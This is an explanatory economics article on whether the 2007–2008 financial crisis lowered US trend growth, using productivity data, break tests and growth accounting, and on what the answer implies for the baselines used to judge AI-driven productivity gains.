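# Did the 2007–2008 financial crisis change long-run US growth, and what does the answer mean for forecasts of an AI-driven acceleration?

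## The slowdown and why AI forecasters argue about it

The US economy has grown more slowly since the mid-2000s than it did in the decade before. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the deepest recession since the 1930s came around the time growth slowed, and economists still disagree about whether the crisis caused the slowdown. Their disagreement now matters to people who forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI), because estimating how much AI adds to growth requires estimating how fast the economy would have grown without it.

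The crisis started when a speculative housing bubble burst. Home prices fell by about 30 percent on average between mid-2006 and mid-2009, and the S&P 500 share index lost 57 percent between October 2007 and March 2009. The net worth of households and nonprofit organisations fell by about $14 trillion from a peak of $69 trillion, according to Rich's *The Great Recession*. Households and firms, suddenly poorer, cut their spending. During the Great Recession, which lasted from December 2007 to June 2009, output fell by 4.3 percent, and unemployment rose from 5 percent to a peak of 10 percent. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its main interest rate from 5.25 percent to nearly zero and bought about $1.75 trillion of bonds, while Congress passed stimulus laws in 2008 and 2009. Even so, output took more than three years from the start of the recession to regain its peak, according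 to Brookings' *Nine facts about the Great Recession*.

The recovery surprised economists more than the recession had. The expansion that began in June 2009 was the slowest since the Second World War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Slow Growth in the Current U.S. Economic Expansion* noted seven years into it. Standard theory had instead predicted a burst of catch-up growth after such a deep recession, which would have left the long-run average growth rate unchanged.

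### What the growth figures measure

"Growth" can refer to several different measures, which can grow at different rates. For example, the 1,000 people on an island might work one million hours a year and produce goods and services worth $50 million, or $50,000 per person and $50 per hour worked. A year later, their output sells for about 4.5 percent more, but prices have risen by 2 percent. Real GDP, the value of everything produced after adjusting for price changes, is therefore up by about 2.5 percent, to $51.25 million. The population has grown by 1 percent, but hours worked have grown by only 0.5 percent because some islanders have retired. So real GDP per person is up by 1.5 percent, while labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked, is up by 2 percent.

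Some of that 2 percent comes from equipment. Suppose the island's stock of machines, buildings and software grew by 3.5 percent, or 3 percent per hour worked, and the owners of this capital receive a third of all income. Economists use that income share as capital's weight in production, so this capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour worked, contributes a third of 3 percent, or 1 percentage point. The other point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. TFP growth includes the effects of better techniques and management. Statisticians never observe it directly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) points out, so any error in the figures for capital or labour becomes an error in TFP.

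Suppose the islanders panic, and output falls by 2 percent one year, then jumps by 7.2 percent the next. Output ends up almost exactly where two years of 2.5 percent growth would have put it. The island has had a recession and a recovery, but its trend growth, the rate after removing the ups and downs of the business cycle, has stayed at 2.5 percent. After 2009, forecasters expected something like this in the United States.

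The usual US series for labour productivity covers the nonfarm business sector, which accounted for about 76 percent of GDP in 2024. It leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and private households, whose output is often hard to measure separately from the work that goes into it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) divides an index of the sector's real output by an index of the hours worked by everyone in it, including owners and unpaid family members. It publishes the result every quarter but TFP only once a year, which is one reason arguments about the latest data are nearly always about labour productivity.

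### Slower than when?

The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* divides postwar labour productivity growth into four periods. The last column below adds how long output per hour would take to double at each period's growth rate.

| Period | Average growth, percent a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–72 | 2.9 | 24 |
| 1973–96 | 1.5 | 47 |
| The next ten years | 2.9 | 24 |
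| The fifteen years through 2022 | 1.6 | 44 |

Productivity has grown more slowly since the crisis than it did from roughly 1997 to 2005. But growth in the fifteen years through 2022 was, if anything, a little higher than from 1973 to 1996. The postwar average of 2.2 percent doesn't match the growth rate in any of the four periods. Someone who knew only the record since 1973 might well ask why growth was so high around 2000, when firms were putting computers and the internet to use, and find the slower growth since then unremarkable.

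The slowdown is still large. If output per hour had grown at 2.9 percent a year instead of 1.6 percent over those last fifteen years, it would have been about 21 percent higher by the end.

The comparison also depends on which years are included. In 2016, the Congressional Research Service reported that productivity grew by 1.1 percent a year in 2008–2015 and 1.5 percent in 1974–1995, so the new slump looked worse than the old one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now gives 1.5 percent a year for the whole business cycle from 2007 to 2019, the same as the 1974–1995 rate. Most of the slowdown disappears if the data are split at the turn of the century. The Congressional Research Service found growth of 2.2 percent a year for 1950–1999 and 2.0 percent for 2000–2024, because the second period includes the last of the fast years as well as the slow ones.

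GDP per person looks much worse. In the 2016 figures, it grew by 0.5 percent a year in 2008–2015, compared with 1.9 percent in 1974–1995. The recession at the start of the later period pulls the average down, and over the same years a shrinking share of the population was working or looking for work. Growth in GDP per person had already dropped before the crisis, from 2.6 percent a year in the late 1990s to 1.5 percent in 2001–2007, while productivity growth barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.2 percent. The GDP figures therefore suggest that the slowdown began several years before the crisis, and those productivity figures suggest a later start, but dating it requires better tools than period averages.

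### A lower level or a lower rate

A crisis can leave output permanently lower in two ways, with very different consequences for a forecast. If an index of output starts at 100 and would grow by 2 percent a year without a crisis, a level loss might cut output by, say, 5 percent in the first year, after which growth returns to 2 percent. In a growth-rate loss, output doesn't drop suddenly, but growth might fall to 1.5 percent and stay there.

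| | No crisis | Level loss | Growth-rate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 102.0 | 96.9 | 101.5 |
| After 5 years | 110.4 | 104.9 | 107.7 |
| After 10 years | 121.9 | 115.8 | 116.1 |

After ten years, both losses leave output about 5 percent below the path without a crisis. Average growth over the decade is also nearly the same, at 1.5 percent a year, because the first economy had one terrible year and grew by 2 percent in each of the other nine. An average that starts before the crisis therefore does not show which loss occurred. But in the eleventh year the first economy grows by 2 percent and the second by 1.5 percent. By the twentieth year, the first is still 5 percent below the path without a crisis, while the second is more than 9 percent below it.

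Evidence from many countries mostly suggests that financial crises lower the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. *Financial Crises Tend to Have Long Impact on the Economy* (IMF, 2009) describes an IMF study of 88 banking crises over four decades. On average, seven years after a crisis, output per person was still about 10 percent below its earlier trend, but growth had recovered. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (IMF, 2018) likewise describes recoveries in which growth returns to its long-run rate but output does not return to its old path. These averages cover countries that fared very differently, some of which ended up above their old trend.

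Growth-rate losses do appear in a broader sample of recessions. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, examined 122 recessions of all kinds in 23 advanced economies. About two-thirds left output below its previous trend, and in roughly half of those cases the gap kept widening. They warn that weak output after a recession is little proof that the recession caused it. An oil shock might cause both, or people who expect slower growth might cut their spending and cause the recession.

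### Three kinds of explanation

Some economists hold that the crisis caused the slowdown because firms put off investment, workers who lost their jobs drifted out of the labour force, and the economy's capacity never fully recovered, an effect known as hysteresis. Others hold that trend growth had begun to slow before the crisis, probably because the gains from information technology were running out, and that the recession was a separate shock. A third group argues that official figures miss much of the value of software, free online services and quality improvements, so true growth slowed less than measured growth, or perhaps hardly at all.

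The camps are less fixed than this suggests. In 2014 the Stanford economist Robert Hall tried to measure the crisis's lasting harm. According to a summary of his work in *This is why the recession still hurts* (Pathe, 2014), output in 2013 was 13 percent below its 1990–2007 trend, and Hall counted weak TFP and low labour force participation among the crisis's durable effects. Three years later, in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017) named the same two factors as the main reasons for the slow recovery, but concluded that both were largely unrelated to the crisis. More than one explanation can be true, and the Congressional Research Service thinks some combination is likely.

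### What this has to do with AI

Forecasters of AI's effect on growth use the episode to choose a baseline, the growth path they would expect without AI. This choice can determine whether there appears to be any AI effect. In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI was already raising US productivity. He compared productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025 with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. That leaves 1.3 points to explain. The gap shrinks to half a point if the baseline is the postwar average of 2.2 percent, and disappears if it is the 2.9 percent of the years around 2000.

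Which comparison is right depends on why growth slowed. If the after-effects of the crisis held growth down for a time and then faded, growth would have picked up even without AI, and 1.4 percent is too low a baseline. If the trend slowed earlier for technological reasons, we should expect growth of about 1.5 percent, and several years at 2.5 percent would need a new cause. AI could be that cause, though Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had spread. Mismeasurement complicates the comparison if the error grows as the economy becomes more digital, because it could then hide part of whatever AI adds. A constant error would matter little, since it would lower the baseline and the new figures alike.

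The baseline matters more when the expected effect of AI is small. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quotes him contrasting this with the 10 percent a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Growth of 10 percent would stand out against any baseline in the postwar record. A gain of one point is smaller than the difference between the fast and slow periods in the table above, which arose without AI.

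Forecasters also look to the episode for evidence of how long it takes to recognise a change of trend, and the record suggests that it takes years. Economists widely believe that policymakers in the 1970s were slow to notice that productivity growth had slowed, and that they added to the decade's inflation by overstimulating the economy. After 2009, professional forecasters regularly predicted more output growth than the country got. Fernald and colleagues show that the same forecasters were too pessimistic about unemployment, which fell faster than they expected. If weak spending had been the only problem, employment should have fallen short of forecasts too. The forecasters were roughly right that the job market would recover, but they overestimated the underlying growth trend for years.

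Statistical methods can shorten the wait. James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model to separate lasting shifts in productivity growth from noise. According to the Cleveland Fed, it would have detected the 1997 speed-up and the 2005 slowdown within about two years of each, but it also gave some false alarms, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises the data, and a single release in 2026 raised its estimate of average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. On this record, if AI began to lift the trend during 2026, economists should not expect to be sure of it before 2028.

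## Separating the recession from the trend and dating the change

To find out when US growth slowed, economists have to separate the slowdown from a recession that struck at about the same time. The crudest method is to extend the pre-crisis trend in output and measure how far below it the economy ended up, which doesn't separate the two.

Hall (2015), in *Quantifying the Lasting Harm to the U.S. Economy from the Financial Crisis*, calculated the 13 percent shortfall for 2013 from a trend line based on the years 1990 to 2007. Only 2.2 of those 13 percentage points came from high unemployment and short working weeks, which a fuller recovery could still have reversed. So most of the gap was not ordinary recession damage that a recovery would undo, but we can't tell from the trend line whether the crisis caused it.

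### Why the old line is a poor guide

Extending a trend line assumes that output would have kept growing at its old average rate, and that average depends on the year the line starts. The Cleveland Fed's period averages for labour productivity illustrate this. Suppose three economists each calculate average growth from a different starting year to 2007, then extend it for six years. Actual productivity grew by roughly 1.6 percent a year over those six years.

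| Line starts in | Average growth to 2007, percent a year | Shortfall after six years, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1973 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1997 | 2.9 | 7 |

The three estimates are for the same economy, but the largest loss is about four times the smallest. Hall's trend line runs from one business-cycle peak to another, which avoids comparing a boom with a slump, but more than half of its years fall in the decade of fast growth around 2000. If that growth was a temporary burst, extending the line would produce a shortfall even without a crisis.

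Lera and Sornette (2016), in *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita*, make a stronger version of this objection. They measured growth in GDP per person from 1947 to 2015 over moving windows of various lengths. In windows of about 12 to 18 months, growth rates cluster around roughly 1 and 3 percent, with the long-run average of 2 percent in the gap between them. They conclude that the US economy alternates between unsustainable booms and periods of consolidation, so growth just before a crash is abnormally high and forecasters should not project it forward. They therefore reject a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that the crisis cost $6 trillion to $14 trillion.

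The general warning is sound, but the evidence doesn't fit this crisis very well. The two clusters merge into one, at about 2 percent, once the windows are about five years wide, so they seem mostly to describe ordinary business cycles. Growth in GDP per person had also already dropped below the long-run average in 2001–2007. The abnormally fast growth came in the late 1990s, which a trend line includes if it starts in 1990 but not if it starts in 2001.

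The level of output in 2007 may also have been too high. *Why Are Some Recoveries Weak and Others Strong?* (Donaldson and Wieland, 2025) compares US states that are more and less exposed to the national business cycle. Around the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, the more exposed states had a stronger boom followed by a bust. In other postwar recessions, they had a deeper fall and then a rebound. If a boom had raised output in 2007, a trend line drawn from that year starts too high, and the economy could return to its true trend without regaining all the output it lost.

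### Removing the cycle with Okun's law

A better comparison asks how fast output should have grown, given what happened to unemployment. Output usually grows faster when unemployment is falling, a regularity known as Okun's law after the economist Arthur Okun. Fernald and colleagues use it to remove the business cycle from the growth figures:

1. They take the quarterly growth rate of a series, such as business output per person, and treat it as a sum: growth = trend + cyclical part + irregular part. The irregular part is whatever the other two don't explain.
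2. To estimate the cyclical part, they regress growth on the change in the unemployment rate in the same quarter, the two quarters before and the two quarters after. The extra quarters matter because output can move earlier or later than unemployment. For business output per person, the coefficients add up to about −2, so a one-point rise in unemployment normally goes with a 2 percent fall in output per person.
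3. They subtract the cyclical part. What remains is the growth that would have been consistent with an unchanged unemployment rate.
4. They average the remainder over a long moving window, which reaches up to 15 years in each direction and gives distant quarters less weight. This average is the trend.

The adjustment makes the recovery look much worse. From mid-2009 to mid-2016, business output per person grew by 1.72 percent a year, about 1.2 points less than in the previous three recoveries. But unemployment fell a long way from a very high level, which would normally have added about 1.46 points a year. Excluding that effect, growth was only 0.26 percent a year, compared with 2.07 percent in the earlier recoveries. The shortfall is therefore 1.81 points a year, or 13.5 percent over the seven years. The similarity to Hall's 13 percent is a coincidence, because Hall compared output with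 an old trend line, while Fernald and colleagues compared this recovery with the previous three.

Labour productivity needs much less correction because hours worked fall along with output in a recession. Its coefficients add up to only 0.28, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and over those seven years the adjustment lowers its growth rate from 1.09 to 1.01 percent a year. TFP moves with the cycle more than labour productivity does, but less than output.

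The method assumes that the unemployment rate has no long-run trend and that it accurately measures slack in the job market. The second assumption is less reliable in a severe recession. If people who lose their jobs give up looking for work, they no longer count as unemployed, and the method attributes their lost output to a weaker trend. Fernald and colleagues varied the number of lags and the years in the sample, and the total shortfall barely changed, mainly because unemployment was close to normal again by mid-2016. However, adding lags more than doubled the estimated sensitivity of labour force participation to unemployment.

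They also ran a check that doesn't use the later path of unemployment. They summarised 123 economic series in six common factors, estimated how those factors behaved from 1984 to the bottom of the recession in 2009, and projected them forward. GDP grew 0.57 points a year less than projected, even though unemployment fell faster than projected. After a rough correction for the unexpectedly strong job market, the shortfall in business output per person was 1.12 points a year, against 0.91 from the comparable Okun calculation. Both figures are smaller than 1.81 because they are measured against what a forecaster would have expected in 2009, when trend growth had already slowed.

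Neither calculation can show when the trend changed, because permanent damage from the recession in 2008 and a slowdown that began in 2000 would both remain in the adjusted figures.

### Looking for the date of a break

A structural break test looks for a date at which average growth changed. For each candidate date, the economist calculates average growth before and after it, then adds up the squared differences between each quarter's growth and the average for its side of the date. The date with the smallest total is the estimated break. The economist then tests whether two averages fit the data better than one by more than chance would explain. A search through 200 dates will nearly always find one that looks like a break, so the test requires a larger difference than it would for a date chosen in advance.

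Quarterly growth is so noisy that the test often misses changes that matter. From 1970 to mid-2018, quarterly real GDP growth averaged 0.68 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points (Baek 2020, *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models*). A drop of 0.25 points a quarter would take a full point off annual growth, which is a very large change. But with ten years of data on each side of the drop, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.18 points if the quarters are independent. The drop is then only 1.4 standard errors, too small to detect reliably even if the economist knows the date.

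Fernald and colleagues tested their cyclically adjusted TFP series for one, two and three breaks in average growth. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least this strong if average growth had never changed.

| Breaks allowed | Dates, 1956–2016 data | p-value | Dates, 1981–2016 data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1973 Q1 | 0.01 | 2006 Q1 | 0.38 |
| Two | 1973 Q1, 2006 Q1 | 0.06 | 1995 Q1, 2006 Q1 | 0.14 |
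| Three | 1973 Q1, 1995 Q4, 2006 Q1 | 0.01 | 1988 Q1, 1995 Q4, 2006 Q1 | 0.25 |

The tests date a break to the first quarter of 2006 in every case but one, and no estimated break falls during or after the recession. But the low p-values in the longer sample mostly reflect the slowdown of the early 1970s. With data from 1981 onwards, the tests can't reject the hypothesis that TFP growth never changed, which would mean that even the boom around 2000 was noise. So early 2006 is the best estimate if a sharp break occurred, but these tests provide only weak evidence that one did.

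Growth could also have slowed gradually. Fernald and colleagues estimated a second model in which trend TFP growth drifts a little every quarter. In this model the trend most likely peaked in the late 1990s or early 2000s, with little chance of a peak after 2006. By 2007 it had fallen about 0.7 percentage points from its peak, with a 67 percent interval from 0.3 to 1.3 points. The long moving average from the Okun procedure also declines before the recession.

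I would be tempting to treat these earlier dates as the strongest evidence against the crisis as a cause, but smoothing can create them.

If trend growth had dropped suddenly in 2008, a moving average that spans 15 years on each side would include slow years from as early as 1993, so the smoothed trend would start falling long before the actual drop. Fernald and colleagues acknowledge that their moving average smooths too much when a change is sharp. The drifting trend can have a milder form of the same problem. Break tests avoid it because they allow for a sudden drop in 2008, and their estimated break date is still 2006.

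Inflation can also help locate the trend. Inflation should fall when output is far below the economy's capacity, so steady inflation suggests that capacity is lower than it seems. In *A Model of the Fed's View on Inflation*, Hasenzagl, Pellegrino and colleagues (2017) model output, unemployment, inflation and inflation expectations as sharing one business cycle, with a separate trend for output. Their estimates imply that potential output had been weakening since about 2000. This result relies on a stable link between slack and inflation. They find the link fairly stable since the early 1980s after allowing for energy prices, but many other economists have found it weak or unstable.

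### Eo and Morley's two kinds of recession

Eo and Morley (2022), in *Why Has the U.S. Economy Stagnated since the Great Recession?*, applied a standard test for structural breaks to real GDP itself and found two, in the second quarter of 1984 and the first quarter of 2006. The first coincides with the start of the Great Moderation, when US growth became much less volatile. At the second, average growth fell from 0.80 to 0.41 percent a quarter, or from about 3.2 to 1.6 percent a year.

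The date of that second break is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence set, which contains the dates that a test at the 5 percent level can't rule out, runs from the third quarter of 1991 to the third quarter of 2011. That range includes the whole technology boom and the whole financial crisis, so the test's best estimate of 2006 doesn't prove that the slowdown began before the crisis.

A standard test treats a recession's quarters like any others, so a severe recession can produce a false break or shift the estimated date of a real one towards the recession. Suppose GDP grew by 0.80 percent in every quarter of a decade except for the six quarters of the Great Recession, when it shrank by about 0.7 percent a quarter. Average quarterly growth for the decade would be a little under 0.6 percent, although the trend had not changed. That drop is more than half of the fall from 0.80 to 0.41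 percent.

Eo and Morley deal with this by using a regime-switching model, in which the economy moves between an expansion and two kinds of recession. An L-shaped recession permanently lowers the level of GDP. After a U-shaped recession, GDP grows faster than normal until it returns to its earlier path. Eo and Morley estimate the probability of each state in each quarter from the growth figures, rather than labeling the recessions in advance. They also allow trend growth to change.

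The model treats the collapse of 2008–09 as part of the recession, so it distorts the estimate of trend growth much less. Growth in the remaining quarters varies far less, which makes a change in its average easier to date. Using this model, Eo and Morley can reject a break in trend growth at any date after the second quarter of 2006. They conclude that the Great Recession left output below potential for a long time but did little permanent damage to its level. GDP eventually returned to a path that had flattened before the recession, apparently because productivity growth had slowed.

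This is the best evidence on timing that GDP alone provides, but it depends on the two shapes being right. A crisis that held back growth for ten years without permanently lowering it would match neither shape well. The model would fit those years as a long slump, a lower trend or some of each.

### Economists who read the figures differently

Luo, Huang and Startz used the same two shapes but reached a different conclusion about the recession. *Are Recoveries all the Same* (2021) estimated the probability that each postwar recovery was U-shaped, and found that most of the earlier recessions were U-shaped but the more recent ones were L-shaped. *Recessions, Recoveries, and Leverage* (2025) attributes this to debt. It finds that economies with high leverage, meaning heavy borrowing, tend not to return to their old path after a recession, and US leverage has risen since the war. The paper also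 reports strong evidence that the Great Recession was L-shaped.

Separating the recession from the trend is hard partly because the shape of a recovery depends on the trend used to judge it. GDP grew by about 2.1 percent a year from mid-2009 to mid-2016. If the trend was still 3.2 percent, GDP fell further below it, and the recession looks L-shaped or worse. If the trend had fallen to 1.6 percent, GDP gained about 3 percent on it, which looks like the start of a slow U-shaped recovery. When a trend changes just before a deep recession, economists have to estimate both the new trend and the shape of the recovery from the same growth figures.

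If the recession were L-shaped, the crisis would account for more of the gap between output and its old trend than Eo and Morley attribute to it. That alone would not change the date of the slowdown, because trend growth could have fallen in 2006 and the crisis could then have lowered the level of output as well.

Hartl, Tschernig and Weber (2020), in *Fractional trends and cycles in macroeconomic time series*, show how much these divisions depend on an assumption about persistence, which they measure with a number, d. Shocks to the trend eventually fade if d is below 1, permanently change the level of output if d equals 1, as is usually assumed, and are even more persistent if d is higher. Models that fix d at 1 often produce a jumpy trend and a noisy cycle, and tend to put much of a recession into the trend. When Hartl and colleagues estimated d from the data, they got a smooth trend and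 a cycle that picks up every official US recession. But they cite a 90 percent confidence interval for GDP's d of 0.51 to 1.44, so we can't tell from GDP data alone whether shocks to output last. This is a good reason to use unemployment and inflation data as well.

Kim and Chon question whether trend growth broke at a particular date. They find that it changed gradually, which agrees with the drifting-trend estimates for TFP.

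Baek allows for only one break in the postwar period and dates it to the first quarter of 1973. The usual method had given very different dates depending on when the data ended. It put the break in 2000 with data from 1947 to mid-2018, but in 1953 when Baek ended the data in early 2007. Across 54 samples with different end dates, the estimate was 2000 in about half, 2006 in a fifth and 1953 in a sixth.

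The formula explains why. If T is the number of quarters and k is the candidate date, the usual method picks the k that maximises

√[(k/T)(1 − k/T)] × |average after k − average before k|.

For a date near either end of the sample, one of the averages covers only a few quarters and can be very high or low by chance. The square root reduces the influence of these dates, but not enough when the real break is small, so Baek multiplies by it again. To be chosen over a date in the middle, a date 1 percent of the way into the sample then needs a difference in averages about 25 times as large, instead of 5 times. With this correction, and with only average growth allowed to change, the estimated break was in 1973 in all 54 samples.

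That result is compatible with a second slowdown in the 2000s. A model that allows only one break in seventy years may detect the larger one, and Fernald and colleagues also got 1973 for TFP when they allowed one break. The correction also favours dates near the middle of the sample, while 2006 is more than four-fifths of the way through. When Baek simulated small breaks 85 percent of the way through a sample, the corrected method dated them too early by an average of 27 to 34 percent of the sample's length. The error shrank as the breaks got larger, so it should be smaller for a halving of GDP growth, but the estimated date would still tend to be too early.

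### Evidence from before the recession

Most of the estimates that place the slowdown in the 2000s use data from after 2008, so the recession could have influenced them. Productivity figures from before the recession are safer evidence. Fernald and colleagues report that TFP in private business grew by 2.05 percent a year in 2000–2004, 0.32 percent in 2004–2007 and 0.26 percent in 2007–2014, so nearly all of the drop came before the recession. Three years is a short period for such a noisy series, but unemployment was falling for most of it, which normally raises TFP growth. Labour productivity growth seemed to hold up in 2001–2007 because that average combines several very fast years with the slow ones that followed.

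Forecasters noticed some of this at the time. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years was still close to 2.5 percent in 2006. It later fell by about one percentage point, and half of that decline came between 2006 and early 2008, before the worst of the crisis. By then, some economists had also published reports of weaker TFP growth.

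Growth in intellectual property investment, which includes software, research and development, and films and books, slowed earlier still. This investment grew by 8.1 percent a year from 1975 to 2000, 3.5 percent from 2000 to 2007 and 3.0 percent after that. Because it is an input to productivity, we can't use it to date the slowdown in output, but its timing fits a decline that began several years before the crisis.

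The crisis is therefore very unlikely to have started the productivity slowdown, but it could have prolonged it. TFP grew about 0.3 percent a year both before and after 2007, which might mean that the original cause persisted, or that it faded and damage from the crisis replaced it.

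## Dividing the missing output among its sources

Business output per person depends on how many people work and how much equipment they have, as well as on TFP, so slow TFP growth can't account for all of the 13.5 percent shortfall. Economists use growth accounting to divide the shortfall among these three sources.

### The growth accounting identity

Output per person equals hours worked per person multiplied by output per hour. This is true by definition, because the hours cancel. The growth rate of a product is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the things multiplied, so

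growth in output per person = growth in hours per person + growth in output per hour.

Hours per person change when people join or leave the labour force, find or lose jobs, or work longer or shorter weeks. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

Dividing up output per hour takes more work. The standard formula, in which α is capital's share of income, or about a third, is

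growth in output = TFP growth + α × growth in capital + (1 − α) × (growth in hours + growth in labour quality).

Labour quality here means the education and experience of the workforce. Three steps turn this into the version that Fernald and colleagues prefer:

1. Subtract α × growth in output from both sides. The left side becomes (1 − α) × growth in output, and the capital term becomes α × (growth in capital − growth in output). The difference in brackets is growth in the capital–output ratio, the amount of capital per dollar of output.
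2. Divide everything by (1 − α).
3. Subtract growth in hours from both sides, which leaves output per hour on the left.

The result is

growth in output per hour = TFP growth/(1 − α) + [α/(1 − α)] × growth in the capital–output ratio + growth in labour quality.

The two formulas use the same data but can assign very different amounts of a slowdown to capital. Take an economy where α is a third, TFP grows by 1 percent a year, labour quality grows by 0.5 percent, and hours per person and the capital–output ratio are constant. Output per hour grows by 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 percent a year, and so does output per person. Then TFP growth falls to 0.4 percent, and hours per person start to shrink by 0.6 percent a year as the population ages. Firms cut investment to keep capital in line with output. Output per hour now grows by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 percent and output per person by only 0.5 percent, a shortfall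 of 1.5 points.

| Source of the 1.5-point shortfall | Standard formula | Rearranged formula |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Hours per person | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Capital | 0.5 | 0 |

Firms invested less only because output was growing more slowly. The standard formula treats weak investment as a separate cause and attributes half a percentage point of lost annual growth to it. The rearranged formula counts firms' reaction to slower growth as part of the effect of TFP and hours.

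### Where the 13.5 percent went

Fernald and colleagues applied the rearranged formula to the recovery, after removing the business cycle with Okun's law.

| Source | Shortfall, points a year | Total over seven years, percent |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.96 | 7.0 |
| Labour force participation | 0.85 | 6.1 |
| Capital–output ratio | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Labour quality | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| Other changes in hours per person | −0.15 | −1.1 |
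| All sources | 1.81 | 13.5 |

The items in the last column add up to 13.0 rather than 13.5 because each compounds separately. Unemployment contributes nothing, since the cyclical adjustment removes it. With the standard formula, the same data give 5.1 percent for TFP, 3.8 percent for capital, and 4.0 percent for hours and labour quality together.

About one of the six points attributed to participation comes from a rise in earlier recoveries that had since ended. After cyclical adjustment, participation fell by 0.69 percent a year from 2009 to 2016, but it had grown by an average of 0.15 percent a year in the three previous recoveries. Women had entered the labour force in large numbers from the 1960s to the 1980s, an increase that could not continue indefinitely.

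### Weak investment as cause or consequence

After cyclical adjustment, business investment added only 0.13 percentage points a year to GDP growth in this recovery, compared with 0.47 points in the previous three. The crisis may have left firms short of credit or too nervous to invest.

Fernald and colleagues disagree. Firms buy capital to produce output, so they need less of it when output grows slowly. If tight credit or fear had reduced investment beyond that, capital should have become scarce relative to output and earned unusually high profits. But by 2016 the capital–output ratio was about on its long-term trend, and earnings per dollar of capital fell in 2009, recovered in 2010 and then stayed normal. Investment was also close to what their statistical model predicted from data up to the bottom of the recession.

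They admit a weakness in this argument. When TFP and the labour force grow more slowly, firms need less investment to keep capital growing in step with output, so standard theory predicts that the capital–output ratio will rise. It didn't rise, so some capital may be missing after all. They mention two possible reasons, growing market power and the movement of capital-intensive manufacturing abroad, but neither is obviously linked to the recession. Still, a ratio that stays on its old trend doesn't prove that the crisis left investment unharmed.

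Hall had earlier attributed the largest share of the missing output to capital. He used the standard formula to divide the gap between output and its 1990–2007 trend. His figures are for total output, so they include the effect of slower population growth.

| Source of the shortfall, percentage points | By 2010 | By 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| TFP | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Labour force participation | 1.2 | 2.4 |
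| Unemployment | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Population | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Hours per week | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Labour quality and business share of work | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Total | 12.4 | 13.3 |

The total hardly changed in those three years, but its composition did. Unemployment fell and working weeks lengthened, while the losses from capital and participation roughly doubled. By 2013, unemployment and short hours together accounted for 3.0 points. (Hall's abstract gives 2.2 points for the two, which is the figure for unemployment alone.)

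Much of the apparent disagreement about capital comes from the choice of formula. Converting Hall's 2013 figures to the rearranged formula, using his capital weight of 0.38, raises the loss attributed to TFP to 5.6 points and the loss attributed to the labour items, including population, to 9.5. Capital, the largest loss in his original figures, now offsets nearly 2 points of the other losses. This fits Hall's observation that the capital–output ratio was above trend in 2013, even though the capital stock was 13.2 percent below trend.

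Economists still disagree about the cause of the lost capital. Hall compared the return on business capital with the safe interest rate and found that the gap had risen to about 18 percentage points and stayed there through 2013. He concluded that firms were demanding higher returns before investing, and he blamed the crisis for the lost capital. Fernald and colleagues treat steady returns as a sign that investment was normal. Both interpretations may rest on much the same fact, because a normal return on capital looks unusually high next to a safe interest rate near zero.

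Hall was less sure about TFP. Over six-year periods between 1948 and 2007, the standard deviation of TFP growth was 4.4 percentage points, so a shortfall of 3.5 points is not unusual.

### How much of the fall in participation was ageing

The participation rate can fall even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose 80 percent of people under 55 and 40 percent of older people are in the labour force. If the older group grows from 30 to 35 percent of the population, the overall rate falls from 68 to 66 percent.

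Fernald and colleagues made this calculation for about 6,100 groups, defined by age, sex, education, race and marital status. For each group, they separated two effects:

change in participation = sum of (population share × change in rate) + sum of (rate × change in population share).

The overall participation rate fell by 1.8 percentage points from 2010 to 2016. Changes in the make-up of the population account for 0.6 points of the fall, and lower participation within demographic groups accounts for the other 1.2. Demographics account for about half of the fall when it is measured from the end of 2007.

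Ageing alone lowered participation by more than this. But the people turning 55 were better educated than those before them, and better-educated people tend to retire later, which offset some of the effect. Calculations that adjust only for age can therefore overstate the role of demographics.

Hall attributed a similar share to demographics, about 1 of the 3 points lost between the crisis and 2013. He attributed another half point to low job-finding rates, which led the official survey to count many people who were looking for work as outside the labour force. Growth in disability benefits accounted for almost another half point. The remaining point was harder to explain, but Hall thought food stamps and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, might account for some of it. People lose these benefits as they earn more, which works like a tax on earnings.

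Bosworth (2015), in *Impact of the Financial Crisis on Long-Term Growth*, gave demographics a larger role and concluded that only a small part of the fall was cyclical. This dispute has a limited effect on forecasts because Bosworth expected the demographic decline to continue for decades, and Fernald and colleagues expected the rest of the decline to persist too.

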